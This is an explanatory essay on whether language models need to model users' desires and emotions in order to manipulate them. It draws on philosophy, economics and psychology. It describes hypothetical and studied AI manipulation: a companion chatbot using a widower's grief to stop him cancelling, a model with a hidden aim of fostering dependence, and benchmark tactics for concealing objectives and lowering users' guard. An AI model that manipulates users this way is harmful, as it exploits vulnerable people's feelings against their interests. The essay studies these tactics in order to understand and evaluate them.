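# Modeling Desires and Emotions as the Basis of Manipulation by Language Models

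## What is manipulation through desires and emotions?

Manipulation is influence that bypasses, pressures or corrupts a person's reasoning rather than giving them good reasons. The best-known method is lying, which aims to change beliefs. A manipulator can also influence what a person wants, fears or feels, sometimes without changing their beliefs. Philosophers have argued for decades about how people do this to one another. The same questions now arise for language models, because many people discuss their troubles with these models at length.

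A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to hold a conversation. Its replies depend on the text it receives, which includes the user's messages and any profile or notes from earlier chats that the operator has added. If that text shows that the user is lonely, the model can reply differently because of it, and in that limited sense the model represents the user.

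Suppose a widower pays a monthly fee for a companion app, a chatbot that acts as a friend. He is running short of money, and one evening he opens the cancellation page. Before he can finish, the chatbot sends a message saying that he wrote in March that evenings were the worst part of his day, that he has chatted every evening since, that Sunday would have been his wedding anniversary, and that cancelling will delete the conversations. He closes the page and keeps paying.

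Every statement in the message is true, and the chatbot does not even claim it will miss him. He already knew all four facts, and his beliefs about his bank balance have not changed. Yet it is hard to call this anything but manipulation. The message worked because it drew on his feelings and desires, and hardly at all on any false beliefs. So does a language model's ability to represent desires and emotions matter more for manipulation than its ability to represent beliefs?

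### Knowing a feeling and sharing it

Psychologists use the term theory of mind for the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and emotions to others, and to use these attributions to predict or influence behaviour. For example, when a colleague who is running late looks for her keys in the wrong drawer, an observer uses theory of mind to infer that she believes the keys are there, feels flustered and desperately wants to leave.

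Belief modeling is representing what a person knows or takes to be true. It is also called cognitive theory of mind when contrasted with affective theory of mind. Affective modeling is representing what a person wants, fears or feels. It covers both desires and emotions, which can occur separately. A person can calmly want a new phone, or grieve without wanting anyone to do anything about it. Both concern what matters to the person, rather than what the person thinks is true. It is disputed whether anyone can change a desire without also changing some belief.

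Manipulating someone this way does not require affective empathy, which is sharing another person's feeling. A swindler who preys on the bereaved has to recognise their grief but doesn't have to feel it. Likewise, the companion app needs only a representation of the widower's loneliness to select the message that will keep him using the app, so whether a language model feels anything can stay an open question here.

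### Rational persuasion, coercion and deception

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is any attempt to change beliefs or behaviour through communication. Manipulation and rational persuasion are both kinds of persuasion in this sense. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish related concepts using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work later in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on light evenings, so late shifts would bring in more commission. She can also offer overtime pay. In both cases she openly gives the staff a reason to work later, which they can consider and reject.

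If the manager threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she coerces them. Coercion leaves the victim only one acceptable option, but it doesn't impair their judgment. It depends on that judgment, because a threat works only on someone who understands it. If the manager has no authority to sack anyone, she is also deceiving them, which means causing them to believe something false. Susser and colleagues regard nearly all deception as manipulation, but they don't think all manipulation involves deception. A person who knows that their partner still feels guilty about last week can wear the partner down by mentioning it during an unrelated disagreement, even if everything they say is true.

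Researchers who test language models have adopted much of this framework. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, defines rational persuasion as relying on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and manipulation as trying to get around or weaken the target's capacity to reason. It also separates two harms. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to subvert another person's reasoning, whether or not the attempt works. Outcome harm depends on whether the target changes their mind or behaviour, and on whether the change goes against their interests. If the widower had cancelled anyway, the app would have done him only process harm.

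### What makes an influence manipulative?

Manipulation has no agreed definition. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) gives the account that bears most directly on desires and emotions. It describes belief, desire and emotion as psychological levers that a manipulator adjusts in another person. Each lever has an ideal setting, and acting manipulatively means trying to move a lever away from that setting.

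Beliefs, desires and emotions have different ideals. A belief ought to be true, and the person ought to attend to it only when it is relevant to the situation. A desire ought to agree with what the person believes they have most reason to do. Temptation violates that ideal because a tempted person can know which course is better and still want the other more. An emotion ought to fit the facts. It also ought to draw attention to what matters most in the situation, which is a large part of what emotions are for.

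Noggle illustrates this last ideal with a couple, Jack and Jill. Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. She and Jack are deciding whose family to visit over the holidays, and Jack brings up the layoffs to make her anxious enough to give in. He doesn't have to say anything false, and Jill's anxiety about her job may be entirely reasonable, but it has nothing to do with the decision. The widower's case is a little less clear-cut, since loneliness does have some bearing on whether to keep a companion app. The objection there has to be that the message gave his loneliness more weight than it deserved when he should have been thinking about the fee.

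On this account, influencing someone's emotions or desires is not wrong in itself. What matters is whether the influencer intends to move them towards the ideal or away from it. Noggle's example is a speaker who describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will feel sad enough to give their suffering its proper weight. A therapist does something similar when using conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's own judgment.

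Noggle holds that the ideal is the influencer's own. He wants manipulation to parallel lying. Just as a liar asserts what he himself disbelieves, a manipulator pushes someone towards what he himself regards as a worse state of mind. A drawback is that sincere people cannot manipulate. An advertiser who believes that a car will make its buyer youthful is not manipulating anyone, and neither is a racist who stirs up fears that he shares, though Noggle adds that they may be guilty of other things. The difficulty is greater for a language model, because it is unclear what it would mean for the model to have a view of how lonely the widower ought to feel.

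In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill accepts most of this account but finds it too broad. Someone can get another person to act more selfishly than he should by appealing to his self-interest. This moves him away from an ideal but doesn't necessarily manipulate him. She therefore adds the condition that the manipulator makes the target fall short of an ideal in ways that typically go against the target's own interest, or are likely to on this occasion.

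The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) classes Noggle's early account as a trickery account. On these accounts, deception tricks a person into a false belief, while manipulation tricks them into any faulty state of mind, such as unwarranted guilt or misplaced suspicion. Nagging is an awkward case because it involves no trick. If a teenager asks for a new phone forty times and the parent finally buys it, the parent is worn out but has no false belief or inappropriate emotion.

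Some writers think of manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which easily accounts for nagging. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, describe a doctor who lets a patient see that he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is unconvinced by the drug but takes it to keep the doctor's goodwill. This kind of pressure is between argument and force. But Iago, in Shakespeare's *Othello*, clearly manipulates Othello without pressuring him when he leaves Desdemona's handkerchief where it will arouse suspicion. Most writers on pressure therefore treat it as one way to manipulate people and allow that there are others.

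In a 2025 book, Noggle tries to explain trickery and pressure with a single account. He argues that both induce mistakes, trickery by producing a faulty state of mind and pressure by getting people to act against their own better judgment. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because a parent who buys the phone to get a quiet evening may have sensibly judged that the quiet was worth the money.

On other accounts, manipulation is influence that bypasses reason. Read literally, this definition covers little more than subliminal advertising as popularly imagined. It excludes guilt trips, for example, because their victims are usually thinking hard. A looser reading that counts any non-rational influence is too broad, since it would make health ministries manipulators for printing pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets.

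*Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?* (Gorin, 2014) describes Jacques, who has concluded after long reflection that life would not be worth living if God did not exist. His cousin James, who stands to inherit from him, finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to him. Jacques carefully considers the arguments, accepts them and kills himself. James used only arguments, and Jacques reasoned well by his own standards, yet Gorin thinks James manipulated him. If Gorin is right, someone can manipulate almost entirely through belief modeling. James has to know what Jacques will want once he stops believing in God, but he does not have to change that desire or arouse any emotion.

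Susser and colleagues define manipulation as imposing a hidden influence on someone's decision-making, usually by exploiting a weakness in how they think or feel, and they argue that it is wrong because it is hidden. A vulnerability is a lasting trait or passing state, such as loneliness, grief or debt, that makes a person easier to influence against their interests. Their clearest example is a leaked Facebook document that an Australian newspaper reported on in 2017. According to the newspaper, Facebook could tell from young people's posts and activity when they felt stressed, defeated or worthless, which would let advertisers target them at those moments. Facebook denied offering any tool to target people by emotional state. Susser and colleagues conclude that the practice would clearly be manipulative if it took place, because few teenagers would know why they were seeing a particular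 advertisement at that moment.

Open guilt trips count against their view. In Barnhill's version, Janice has booked a holiday in Brazil, and her father, who thinks she should save her money, tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She cancels. Janice may see what he is doing and feel guilty anyway. Susser and colleagues would reply that her father coerced her if she could not resist. If she could, the decision was her own, though she gave in to a bad reason. They say the same about friends who parade martinis in front of someone trying not to drink. The reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation. It also makes the verdict on the companion app depend on whether the widower knows how its message was chosen. He can probably guess that the message is meant to keep him paying, but he may have no idea that software picked out his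 remark from March because it was the one most likely to work.

The definition at the start of this section, "bypassing, pressuring or corrupting", joins several of these accounts with an "or". A known drawback is that it does not explain what a nagging teenager and Iago have in common. Shlomo Cohen, in another book from 2025, suggests that there may be no single common element, and that manipulation is a cluster of features that cases display to varying degrees. A list is good enough for studying language models. A narrower definition would stipulate whether an openly emotional appeal can manipulate, which is a large part of what needs investigating.

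### People in general and one person in particular

Barnhill also distinguishes intricate manipulation from blunt manipulation. Her example of intricate manipulation is fictional, loosely based on a journalist's account of the Bush administration. Dick Cheney wants George W. Bush to approve some controversial policies and knows that Bush is insecure and needs to see himself as a tough guy. So he tells Bush that he is the kind of man who makes the decisions others are too timid to make. Her example of blunt manipulation is a homeowner who bakes cookies before an open house. The homeowner doesn't need to know anything about the buyers, because the smell works on nearly everyone.

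Cheney has a model of one individual, while the homeowner has general knowledge of people. A language model can have both. It can learn what people fear, regret and long for from its training text, but anything it represents about a particular user has to come from the conversation or a profile. Personalization is fitting a message to facts about the individual who receives it. A stock appeal is a line that is the same for everyone and needs no information about the individual. "Are you leaving me already?" would have been a stock appeal if the companion app had shown it to every departing customer. Researchers have tested very similar lines on companion apps.

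Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, studied this contrast in an experiment in which 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Participants first answered questions about their background, values and personality. Some then talked to a chatbot that had their profile, and others to one that gave generic replies. In the paper's opening example, a user writes about feeling alone. A model with a hidden aim of increasing dependence offers to be the one place the user comes to, and adds that it knows the user is introverted. Without the remark about introversion, the offer would suit almost any lonely person.

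Whether a manipulator models a particular person is a separate question from whether it models beliefs or feelings. An app could model one customer's beliefs in detail, including what he thinks the subscription costs and whether he knows about the cheaper plan, without modeling his moods. Someone who writes a stock appeal may understand loneliness well but have no idea who will read it. The success of a stock appeal is therefore evidence both that emotions matter and that a manipulator doesn't need to model the emotions of the person it is addressing.

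### Three senses of "precondition"

Calling affective modeling a precondition for manipulation could mean that manipulation cannot occur without it, that it makes manipulation more effective, or that its presence is a useful warning sign. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support another.

The strongest claim is that manipulation requires modeling desires and emotions, and a single counterexample would refute it. James's arguments look like one, at least if affective modeling has to involve feelings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another candidate, an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whichever ones raise a target figure such as time spent on a platform. It could settle on a design that anyone would call manipulative if a person had chosen it, without representing any user's mind. Whether that is manipulation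 depends on whether manipulation requires intent. Noggle's 1996 account and that of Susser and colleagues both require it, so under them the algorithm by itself manipulates nobody, though its owner might. The philosopher Michael Klenk requires only that the influencer disregard whether the method shows people good reasons, so on his view an indifferent algorithm can qualify. A definition that requires intent also requires a little theory of mind, since a person cannot set out to push someone's emotions off course without some idea of what those emotions are, even one as general as the homeowner's idea about cookies.

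To test whether information about what a person wants or feels makes manipulation more effective, an experiment has to compare the same model, pursuing the same goal, with and without that information. Susser and colleagues make a claim of this kind about targeting. They count hidden influence as manipulation even when it is the same for everyone, but they think close targeting makes it more effective and therefore more worrying. To show that modeling desires and emotions matters more than modeling beliefs, an experiment would also have to vary what the model knows about the person's beliefs.

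A useful warning sign of manipulation has to appear more often in systems that manipulate than in systems that do not, though it need not be necessary for manipulation or make it more effective. Affective modeling has an obvious weakness here, because good counsellors, teachers and salesmen also pay close attention to what people want. In a companion to her Cheney case, Barnhill describes the adviser Karl Rove, who also wants the policies approved. Rove knows that Bush would like to be re-elected and tells him that decisions that look tough will help. He understands Bush's desires as well as Cheney does, but Barnhill does not count this as manipulation, because Rove presents the desire to Bush as a reason that Bush can accept or reject.

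## Does changing what someone wants or feels differ from changing what they believe?

Suppose the widower's companion app offers him a place at a weekly supper club for an extra fee. He would like a friend but doubts he will find one among strangers. Economists commonly model a choice like this by valuing acceptance at p × u − cost, where p is how likely he thinks he is to make a friend, u is how much he wants one, and cost covers the fee and the bother of going out. Refusing is worth 0 because it leaves him where he is.

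He puts p at 0.2, u is 30 and the cost is 10. Accepting is worth 0.2 × 30 − 10 = −4 and refusing is worth 0, so he refuses. The units are arbitrary, and only the comparison between the two options matters.

The chatbot could change his answer with a lie. If it tells him that two in five members make a friend, when the true figure is one in five, p rises to 0.4 and accepting is worth +2. Without changing the odds, it could instead dwell on the Sunday lunches he used to cook with his wife until he wants company twice as much. That raises u to 60, and accepting is again worth +2. Or it could tell him, truthfully, that the organiser has already laid a place for him and will be hurt if he stays away. Accepting is still worth −4, but guilt lowers the value of refusing to −5, so he goes.

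| | p | u | Accepting | Refusing | What he does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No influence | 0.2 | 30 | −4 | 0 | Refuses |
| Lie about the odds | 0.4 | 30 | +2 | 0 | Accepts |
| Stirred want | 0.2 | 60 | +2 | 0 | Accepts |
| Guilt | 0.2 | 30 | −4 | −5 | Accepts |

He pays the same fee each time but ends up in different positions. After the lie, he expects to gain and is wrong about the odds. After the talk of Sunday lunches, his position depends largely on whether the longing lasts. If u is back at 30 by the morning, he has bought something he doesn't think is worth the money. After the guilt, he may not be mistaken about anything, but he is worse off than if nobody had asked, because his best option has fallen from 0 to −4.

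Economists have tried to measure the cost of this kind of guilt in dollars. In *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers door to door, and left a flyer on some doorknobs beforehand with the exact time of the visit, so that people could make sure they were in if they wanted to give, or go out if they disliked saying no. They estimated that turning a fundraiser away cost people the equivalent of $3.80 if the charity was from their own state, and $1.40 if it was not. They calculated that the campaigns, on average, left potential donors worse off.

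### What the manipulator has to know

To lie well, the chatbot needs to represent the widower's beliefs. It has to recognize that he is holding back because he thinks the odds are poor, and it needs a sense of which claims he would believe. With u at 30, p has to exceed one third before accepting beats refusing, so claiming that one member in four makes a friend would not be enough, and he might not believe a claim that everyone does.

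To make him want company more, the chatbot has to represent that he misses it and that Sunday lunches trigger that feeling. With p at 0.2, u has to exceed 50. To make him feel guilty, the chatbot has to represent that he hates letting people down, but it needs almost no information about his views on supper clubs. Any guilt worth more than 4 is enough.

Knowing what someone wants also helps a liar choose which lie to tell. If the widower valued making a friend at only 8, he would stay at home even if he were certain of making one, because 8 − 10 = −2. A liar who knew that would lie about something else, perhaps the cooking. This is a good argument for affective modeling, but the same reasoning supports modeling beliefs. If the widower is sure that he will never make a friend, p is 0, and he will stay at home however much he wants one. Since the formula multiplies p and u, a manipulator who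 knows only one of them has to guess whether a lie will work. The one asymmetry is that p cannot exceed 1 while u has no upper limit, though this is a fact about the arithmetic and may not tell us much about people.

### Manipulating people with true beliefs

The best argument for putting desires and emotions first is that a manipulator can succeed while the target believes nothing false. In Noggle's example of the temptation of Christ, Satan reminds the fasting Christ that he is hungry and could turn stones into bread, both of which Christ already knows. In another of Noggle's examples, Hansel and Gretel have agreed to take turns choosing where to eat, but Hansel sulks on Gretel's turn until she gives in. She already knew what he wanted. He played on her sympathy so that she would give his preference more weight than their agreement allowed.

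Flattery and fear can work in the same way. In Barnhill's example, Cheney flattered Bush without telling him anything about the policies. Barnhill also imagines a nurse who gets a stubborn heart patient to take his medicine by asking flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. The patient learns nothing about his heart, but he now wants to please her. Barnhill counts this as manipulation even though it is good for him. A manipulator can also frighten someone just by keeping their attention on a real but remote danger.

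The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with ten tactics that Irving might use to influence Tonya. By a rough count, only three work mainly by changing what Tonya believes: Irving can exaggerate the advantages of what he wants, convince her that her friends will disapprove of the alternative, or make her doubt her own judgment. Most of the others rely on charm, guilt, fear, nagging or threats to sulk. The list illustrates what people call manipulation, but it doesn't show how often people use these tactics or how well they work.

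However, most of these examples show only that manipulation can work without deception, which Akbulut and colleagues accept when they treat deception as a special case of manipulation. The examples don't show that it can work without giving the target new beliefs, because a new belief can be true. The widower did not know that the organiser had laid a place for him, and the chatbot could choose that fact only by representing that he did not know it. Making someone feel guilty often requires a piece of true information, and somebody has to work out which piece the target lacks. Only the purer examples, such as Hansel's sulk, the temptation and the message on the cancellation page, suggest that manipulation can work without new beliefs.

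Even cases that seem to change only a desire may also involve a change of belief. Noggle repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly paid attention only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Noggle takes this as a desire produced by conditioning, with no change of belief. But he concedes in a note that this assumes Skinner had not come to believe his lectures were clearer from there.

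### Do emotions contain beliefs?

Iago makes Othello jealous by getting him to believe that Desdemona is unfaithful, and Othello would not be jealous without that belief. If every emotion depends on a belief in this way, stirring someone's feelings is another way of changing their beliefs, and affective modeling seems to be a special case of belief modeling.

Some philosophers go further and identify emotions with judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on emotion attributes this view, a form of cognitivism, to Robert Solomon, Jerome Neu and Martha Nussbaum. On a common reading of them, being angry with someone is simply judging that they have wronged you. Fearing a dog would be judging that it is dangerous, and frightening someone would be convincing them that something is dangerous.

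Critics object that a person can make such a judgment without feeling anything or being moved to act, and that babies and animals seem to have emotions although they probably can't assent to propositions. The objection most relevant to manipulation is that some feelings persist against the person's own judgment. D'Arms and Jacobson (2003) call these emotions recalcitrant in *The significance of recalcitrant emotion (or, anti-quasijudgmentalism)*. For example, a nervous flyer judges that the plane is safe but is still afraid. If fear were a belief in danger, she would have to believe both that the plane is safe and that it is dangerous.

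Nussbaum accepts this consequence, since she thinks people can hold contradictory judgments. The philosopher Bennett Helm replies that this view attributes the wrong kind of irrationality to the flyer. D'Arms and Jacobson add that a phobic person's overall behaviour resembles an ordinary frightened person's less than it first appears to. For instance, the flyer may be content to put her children on the same plane. They allow that fear of flying could be a poor example, because some of these people may be having panic attacks, or fear having one, rather than fearing the flight itself.

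If the critics are right, a manipulator can frighten someone without convincing them of anything, and telling them the facts afterwards may not help. Researchers can look for recalcitrant fear, which should remain after the person learns and accepts the truth, whereas an influence that worked only through a false belief should fade.

Another kind of theory explains emotion by desire as well as belief. In *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion*, Reisenzein (2009) proposes that a person fears an event when they think it possible but not certain and want it not to happen. The intensity of the fear rises with the believed probability multiplied by the strength of the aversion, which is close to the p × u in the supper club example. If the widower gives a chance of 0.2 to spending Christmas alone, and his aversion to it is 30, the product is 6. Doubling either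 number makes it 12, so someone who wants him to be more afraid can try to increase either his estimate of the chance or his aversion.

Reisenzein thinks beliefs and desires cause emotions, and that emotions are separate states rather than compounds of the two. On his theory, predicting a person's fear requires knowing both what they expect and what they want. This counts against a clean split between affective and belief modeling. It also counts against the idea that belief modeling would be enough, because two people with identical beliefs about Christmas can dread it to very different degrees, and a model of their beliefs alone would predict the same dread for both.

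Classifications of manipulation by language models have the same overlap. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulative behaviour in long conversations, separates cognitive and informational manipulation from affective and psychological manipulation. The affective group includes amplifying a user's anxiety through false pressure. An invented deadline, for example, would do this by making the user believe the deadline is real.

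### Hiding the influence, and aiming it at everyone

A manipulator who wants to stay hidden needs some idea of what the target knows. A swindler, for example, has to keep track of what his victim suspects. If all manipulation is covert, as Susser and colleagues hold, then manipulation might seem to require modeling beliefs. The philosopher Radim Belohrad says that manipulators hide their intentions, which always differ from the ones they project.

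But not all manipulation is hidden, since the parent knows what the nagging teenager wants. Manipulation by software can also stay hidden without the software representing what anyone knows, because users don't see how it selects its messages. The companion app's method would be as invisible to a user who had been suspicious for weeks as to one who had never thought about it. Belief modeling becomes more useful when a model has to deflect suspicion. *CogManip* has a group of strategies for this, such as concealing an objective and making an apparent concession to lower a user's guard.

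A more serious problem for both kinds of modeling is that an appeal that works on nearly everyone requires no model of the individual. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010), a review of field evidence from economics, describes an experiment in which a South African lender randomly varied the letters it sent to customers. Including a picture of an attractive woman raised the take-up of loans by about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points, when rates ranged from 3.25% to 11.75%. Showing one example loan instead of several and not suggesting a use for the money each had a similar effect. Because the lender assigned these features at random, it could not have tailored them to individual customers. The evidence is a little weak, since the features taken together were only marginally significant and no single theory of advertising explains why these ones worked.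 The experiment also did not test whether a letter based on what a particular borrower wanted would have worked better.

### Three positions and the evidence for each

These disagreements leave three broad positions. Few of the people below were writing about theory of mind in language models, so they more often support a position indirectly than state it.

Several accounts of manipulation and persuasion focus on belief. The political theorist Robert Goodin regards manipulation as inherently deceptive, and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon condemns it as a way of inducing false beliefs and expectations. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) presents an economic theory in which a persuader offers people an interpretation of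 data, and people find it more compelling if it explains the data better, given what they already believed. In this theory, a persuader facing several people does better with tailored, private messages. Personalization can therefore make persuasion more effective without any attention to feelings, so an experiment in which it does is not automatically evidence of affective modeling.

If influence works by changing beliefs, it should be stronger on people who are unsure and weaker when the source has a known bias. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found some support for both. In a study of advertisements for a new yogurt, one extra exposure a week had the same effect as a 10-cent price cut on households that had never bought the yogurt. The effect on households that had already bought it was a fifth as large and statistically indistinguishable from zero. In another study, newspaper endorsements shifted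 voting intentions only when they came as a surprise. For a language model, the most direct evidence would be that it influences users more when told what they believe than when told what they want.

Kligman and Culver (1992) describe the manipulator as someone who stops trying to convince people and instead puts pressure on the manipulable parts of their motivation. Miceli (2006), in *Emotional and non emotional persuasion*, argues that emotional persuasion exploits the close connection between people's emotions and their goals, but that it need not be irrational and can reinforce unemotional arguments. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, are concerned that AI systems which learn people's preferences in order to influence their behaviour end up changing those preferences too. They propose a research field devoted to preference change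 and distinguish permissible change from outright preference manipulation.

This position implies that a message can work without conveying any information, and that people should sometimes go out of their way to avoid it. Someone who expected only information would have little reason to hide from it, since they wouldn't have to act on it. The charity experiment fits this well. DellaVigna and Gentzkow report that the advance notice reduced the share of households at home by 10% to 25%, and that giving fell by 30% when the notice had a do-not-disturb box to tick.

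It is harder to show that a message has conveyed no information. In one fundraising experiment, 8.2% of people gave when the letter said that a large sum had already been raised, compared with 3.7% when the sum was small. The larger sum may have made people keener to join in, which would raise u in the formula, or they may have taken it as a sign that the charity was good, which would raise p. The donations would look the same either way. For language models, supporting evidence would be a finding that information about a user's wants or feelings helps more than an equal amount of information about their beliefs.

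Neither desires nor beliefs come first for a persuader. The political scientist Alexander Coppock gives one reason in *Persuasion in Parallel*, where he argues that everyone responds to persuasive information by moving in the same direction by about the same amount. If that is right, a persuader with good information gains little by studying the listener. Shen and colleagues similarly note that targeting has brought mixed gains over generic messages that were already persuasive. Coppock's claim concerns information, so it doesn't cover guilt or flattery, but the lender's letters suggest that some uninformative appeals also work on people in general. In Barnhill's example of manipulating with information, a member of Congress buries the audience in unfamiliar programmes and acronyms, then holds up one alarming chart. The speaker needs to know only that people get lost in detail, not anything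 about individual listeners.

A simple test of this position would be to give a language model another user's profile. If the model did as well as it did with the correct profile, its success could not depend on modeling the user's beliefs or feelings. The researchers would still have to check that the model used the correct profile when given it, because a model that ignored both profiles would produce the same result.

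## What do manipulative people understand about others?

Psychologists have found some evidence that children get better at influencing people as they come to understand other minds, but very little evidence that adults who manipulate a lot are unusually perceptive. Both should be true if manipulation depends on understanding other minds.

### Children understand desires before false beliefs

Toddlers can work out that someone else wants something they themselves dislike. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997), in *Early Reasoning About Desires*, offered children aged 14 and 18 months bowls of crackers and raw broccoli. Nearly all preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods, looked delighted with one and disgusted by the other, held out her hand midway between the bowls and asked for some. When she had looked delighted with the broccoli, seven of the eight 14-month-olds who gave her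 anything gave her crackers. Among the 18-month-olds, 18 out of 26 gave her broccoli.

The numbers are small because many children gave her nothing, including 68% of the younger group. The older children might also have been trying to bring back her happy face without thinking about what she wanted. Repacholi and Gopnik doubt this, because the children seemed more intrigued by the disgusted face and often laughed at it. If they are right, an 18-month-old can already infer someone's desire from their emotion and use it to interpret a request.

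Children understand desires before they understand false beliefs. In 1990 Henry Wellman and Jacqueline Woolley reported that many two-year-olds could predict what a character would do from what the character wanted, but failed closely matched questions about the character's beliefs. Sceptics wondered whether young children understand desires as personal or just assume that people go after whatever is good. In *Children understand subjective (undesirable) desires before they understand subjective (false) beliefs* (2021), Schünemann, Schidelko and colleagues tested desires for undesirable things, which that assumption cannot explain, and found that children still understood these desires before false beliefs.

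Children understand desires before beliefs, but that doesn't mean they understand all affective states before cognitive ones. A scale that Wellman and David Liu published in 2004 ranks five kinds of understanding by difficulty, and hundreds of preschoolers in North America and Europe have followed its order. The easiest is understanding that two people can want different things. Next come understanding that people can believe different things, that someone may not know a fact, and that someone can believe something false. The hardest is understanding that a person can feel one emotion while showing another. Affective modeling therefore includes both the easiest and the hardest items, and a manipulator probably has more use for the hardest. A swindler looking for bereaved people, for instance, will meet many who hide their grief.

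Other researchers have tested whether children use what they understand to persuade people. In a typical task, like those Karen Bartsch and Kamala London studied, a boy wants a pet bird and his mother objects that birds are noisy. The child has to choose or invent an argument for him that answers her objection, such as promising a quiet bird rather than a clean one. *Use of information on belief in creating a persuasive argument* reports on 253 children aged 4 to 8. Older children more often fitted the argument to the parent's belief, and children who understood false beliefs were better at it. In *Nimble negotiators* (2018), Candida Peterson, Virginia Slaughter and Henry Wellman had 167 children aged 3 to 12 hold unscripted persuasive conversations. Some of the children were deaf or autistic, two groups in which theory of mind often develops late. Informative, high-level arguments became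 more common with age in every group.

The apparent support for belief modeling in these results comes partly from the design of the tasks. The boy's obstacle is his mother's belief about noise, so a good answer has to address that belief. If she simply disliked birds, he would need to know what she wanted instead. The tasks also reward relevant arguments, which makes them tests of rational persuasion. They would give no credit to the teenager who asks for a phone forty times, even though asking repeatedly might work.

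### Psychopathy and reading minds

Adults who habitually manipulate others should provide a better test. Psychopathy is a group of personality traits that includes callousness, impulsiveness and a readiness to exploit people. Clinicians count manipulativeness and pathological lying towards the diagnosis, so a high score partly measures how willing someone is to manipulate, but not how often they succeed.

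For a long time, the leading idea was that people with psychopathy understand others well enough but lack affective empathy. In 1996, James Blair and colleagues compared 25 psychopathic offenders with 25 controls, using short stories in which characters lie, bluff, joke or try to persuade someone. The psychopathic group showed no deficit, as Sharp and Vanwoerden (2014) recount. Shamay-Tsoory, Harari and colleagues (2010) later tested 37 men and reported in *The role of the orbitofrontal cortex in affective theory of mind deficits* that offenders with psychopathic tendencies had trouble judging what another person feels.

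Together, these findings suggest that psychopathic manipulators know what people think but are poor at working out what they feel. That would be evidence against the view that manipulation depends mainly on affective modeling. But it isn't clear that the pattern is real. In *Theory of mind and psychopathy*, psychopathic participants showed no general impairment at identifying mental states from photographs of eyes, a task that researchers usually class as affective.

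*Psychopathic traits and theory of mind task performance* (Song, Jones and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies with 7,463 participants in total. People with more psychopathic traits did slightly worse on theory of mind tests, with a correlation of −0.126. If both scores follow a bell curve, about 46% of the more psychopathic half of the population would score in the top half on theory of mind, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Results were similar for tests about thoughts, tests about feelings, and tests that met a stricter definition of theory of mind.

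Song and colleagues also calculated that a study needs about 388 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation this small, while the typical study had about a 22% chance. Blair's study, with 50 participants, could easily have missed it, so the 1996 finding of no deficit doesn't really conflict with the 2023 finding of a slight one.

This counts against the simple claim that manipulators need superior emotional insight. If they did, people with a strong disposition to manipulate should either have that insight or keep failing. Many of these studies recruited people in prison, whose attempts at manipulation may often fail. However, the correlation was no weaker in samples from the general community (−0.170) than in prisons and psychiatric institutions (−0.107), and the difference was not statistically significant. The studies did not select community participants for success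 either, so a small group of perceptive and successful manipulators could still be hidden in the average.

Song and colleagues suggest that people with psychopathic traits may act on assumptions about what others think, or use shallow flattery without really understanding their target. Song's team wants researchers to find out whether these attempts at manipulation succeed.

In a newer study with contrasting results, *Psychopathic meanness is associated with fewer over-mentalizing errors*, Gillespie and Abu-Akel showed 92 adults a 15-minute film about four friends having dinner and asked what the characters were thinking and feeling. Participants who scored higher on meanness, which covers callousness and exploiting others, made fewer mistakes about the characters' thoughts and were less likely to read too much into a scene. Meanness was not significantly linked to mistakes about feelings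 once the analysis adjusted for gender, estimated IQ and autistic traits.

This result is weak evidence because the sample was small and mostly young women, and its average meanness score was 44 on a scale that runs to 57, which is surprisingly high for healthy volunteers. Sharp and Vanwoerden had also used the film with adolescents in psychiatric care, and found that the callous ones read too much into it more often. Even if the new result is right, it is stronger for reading thoughts than for reading feelings.

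### Machiavellianism and emotional intelligence

Machiavellianism is a personality trait that combines manipulativeness with a cynical view of other people. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire about tactics, human nature and morality. The score, like a psychopathy score, measures how willing someone is to manipulate others but is a poor measure of how skilled they are at it.

Shukla and Upadhyay (2025), in *Cold hearts and dark minds*, combined 14 studies in which a total of 5,328 people answered questionnaires about Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and empathy. People high in Machiavellianism reported sharing others' feelings much less than other people did, but understanding them only slightly less. The gap in sharing feelings isn't evidence that manipulators are bad at affective modeling. The gap in understanding is more relevant, but it relies on people's own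 reports of how well they understand others, which can differ from how well they actually do.

Research on emotional intelligence, the ability to recognize, understand and manage emotions, avoids part of this problem. Some researchers test it with questions that have better and worse answers, while others ask people to rate themselves. *The Relationship between Emotional Intelligence and the Dark Triad Personality Traits* (Miao, Humphrey and colleagues, 2019) found that Machiavellian people scored lower on both kinds of measure.

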